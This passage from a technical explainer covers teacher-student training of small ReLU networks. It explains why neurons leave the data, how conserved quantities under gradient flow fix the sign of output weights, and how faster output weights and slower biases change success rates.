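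The initial overlap between the student's random neurons and the teacher's neurons also matters. This overlap predicted better than chance whether a run would succeed and whether it would end out of bounds, but it didn't predict which runs would end in interior minima.

### What disappears with infinite data

To find out which minima come from the edge of the data, Sandbrink and colleagues analysed small networks with infinitely many Gaussian inputs. They also assumed that the output weights adjust instantly to their best values. For one student neuron with output s(x) and one teacher neuron with output t(x), the loss is then proportional to

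1 − E[s t]² / (E[s²] E[t²])

For a given teacher, this depends only on the angle between the two neurons and on the student's offset. In the plotted case, with a teacher offset of 1, there were no bad minima, much as in the earlier theorems for one biased neuron. But if the student started at a large angle to the teacher, its boundary first moved far out and then returned. On a finite dataset, the boundary could move outside the data while moving out and never return.

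Further experiments used ordinary gradient flow on finite data, with each student starting from a short weight vector, zero bias and an output weight of ±0.1. Students whose output weight had the correct sign succeeded less often as the starting angle grew, and none with the wrong sign succeeded from any angle.

The second result follows from the quantity that gradient flow conserves for each neuron, which becomes |w|² + b² − a² with a bias, where a is the output weight. In these runs |w| and |a| both start at 0.1 and b starts at zero, so the constant is zero. The output weight could therefore reach zero only if w and b did too. Gradient flow can approach that point but not pass through it, so an output weight that starts with the wrong sign keeps it.

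For two neurons without biases in two dimensions, whether training reaches the teacher depends on the signs of the teacher's output weights. When the signs were equal, every simulated run reached the teacher at each of 16 teacher angles between 11 and 180 degrees. With opposite signs, at every angle some runs got stuck with both student neurons lined up with the same teacher neuron and the other teacher neuron unmatched. Letting the student neurons develop biases slowly did not get these runs unstuck. This evidence comes from plots and simulated runs, not a proof.

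With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, equal-sign teachers lost their advantage, and students matched them slightly less often than opposite-sign teachers. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute this to neurons leaving the data. This explanation fits their other results, but the comparison changes both the amount of data and the training rule, so it can't separate their effects. Sandbrink and colleagues also describe the effect of the teacher angle inconsistently. For opposite signs and finite data, they write in the main text that failures increase as the angle grows, but in the appendix that success roughly increases.

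### Faster output weights and slower biases

These results suggest letting the output weights learn quickly, so that they have the right sign before any neuron's boundary leaves the data. Sandbrink and colleagues raised the learning rate of the output weights and the output constant, and lowered the learning rate of the hidden biases by the same factor. Success rates rose for all three teacher distributions, and fewer neurons went out of bounds. The opposite change lowered success rates and sent more neurons out of bounds.

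The conserved quantity shows one way this can help. When output weights learn ten times faster and biases ten times slower, gradient flow instead keeps |w|² + 10b² − a²/10 constant. If we start again from |w| = |a| = 0.1 and b = 0, that constant is 0.009 instead of zero. The output weight can therefore pass through zero while the weight vector is still about 0.095 long, so a neuron whose output weight started with the wrong sign can end up with the right one.

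Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, didn't raise success rates in their experiments. Świrszcz and colleagues had found something similar on a classification problem with four data points. With four ReLU neurons, gradient descent solved it in 66% of runs and Adam in 50%.

Holzmüller and Steinwart reach nearly the opposite conclusion about learning rates. In their examples, fast output weights and slow biases cause the failure, and they suggest making the hidden layer learn faster and starting the boundaries at random positions. The conclusions differ because their data leave a gap around zero, so boundaries that start there have to move to be useful. Gaussian inputs are densest around the origin, so a boundary that starts there already divides the data, and a fast bias is more likely to move it out of the data.
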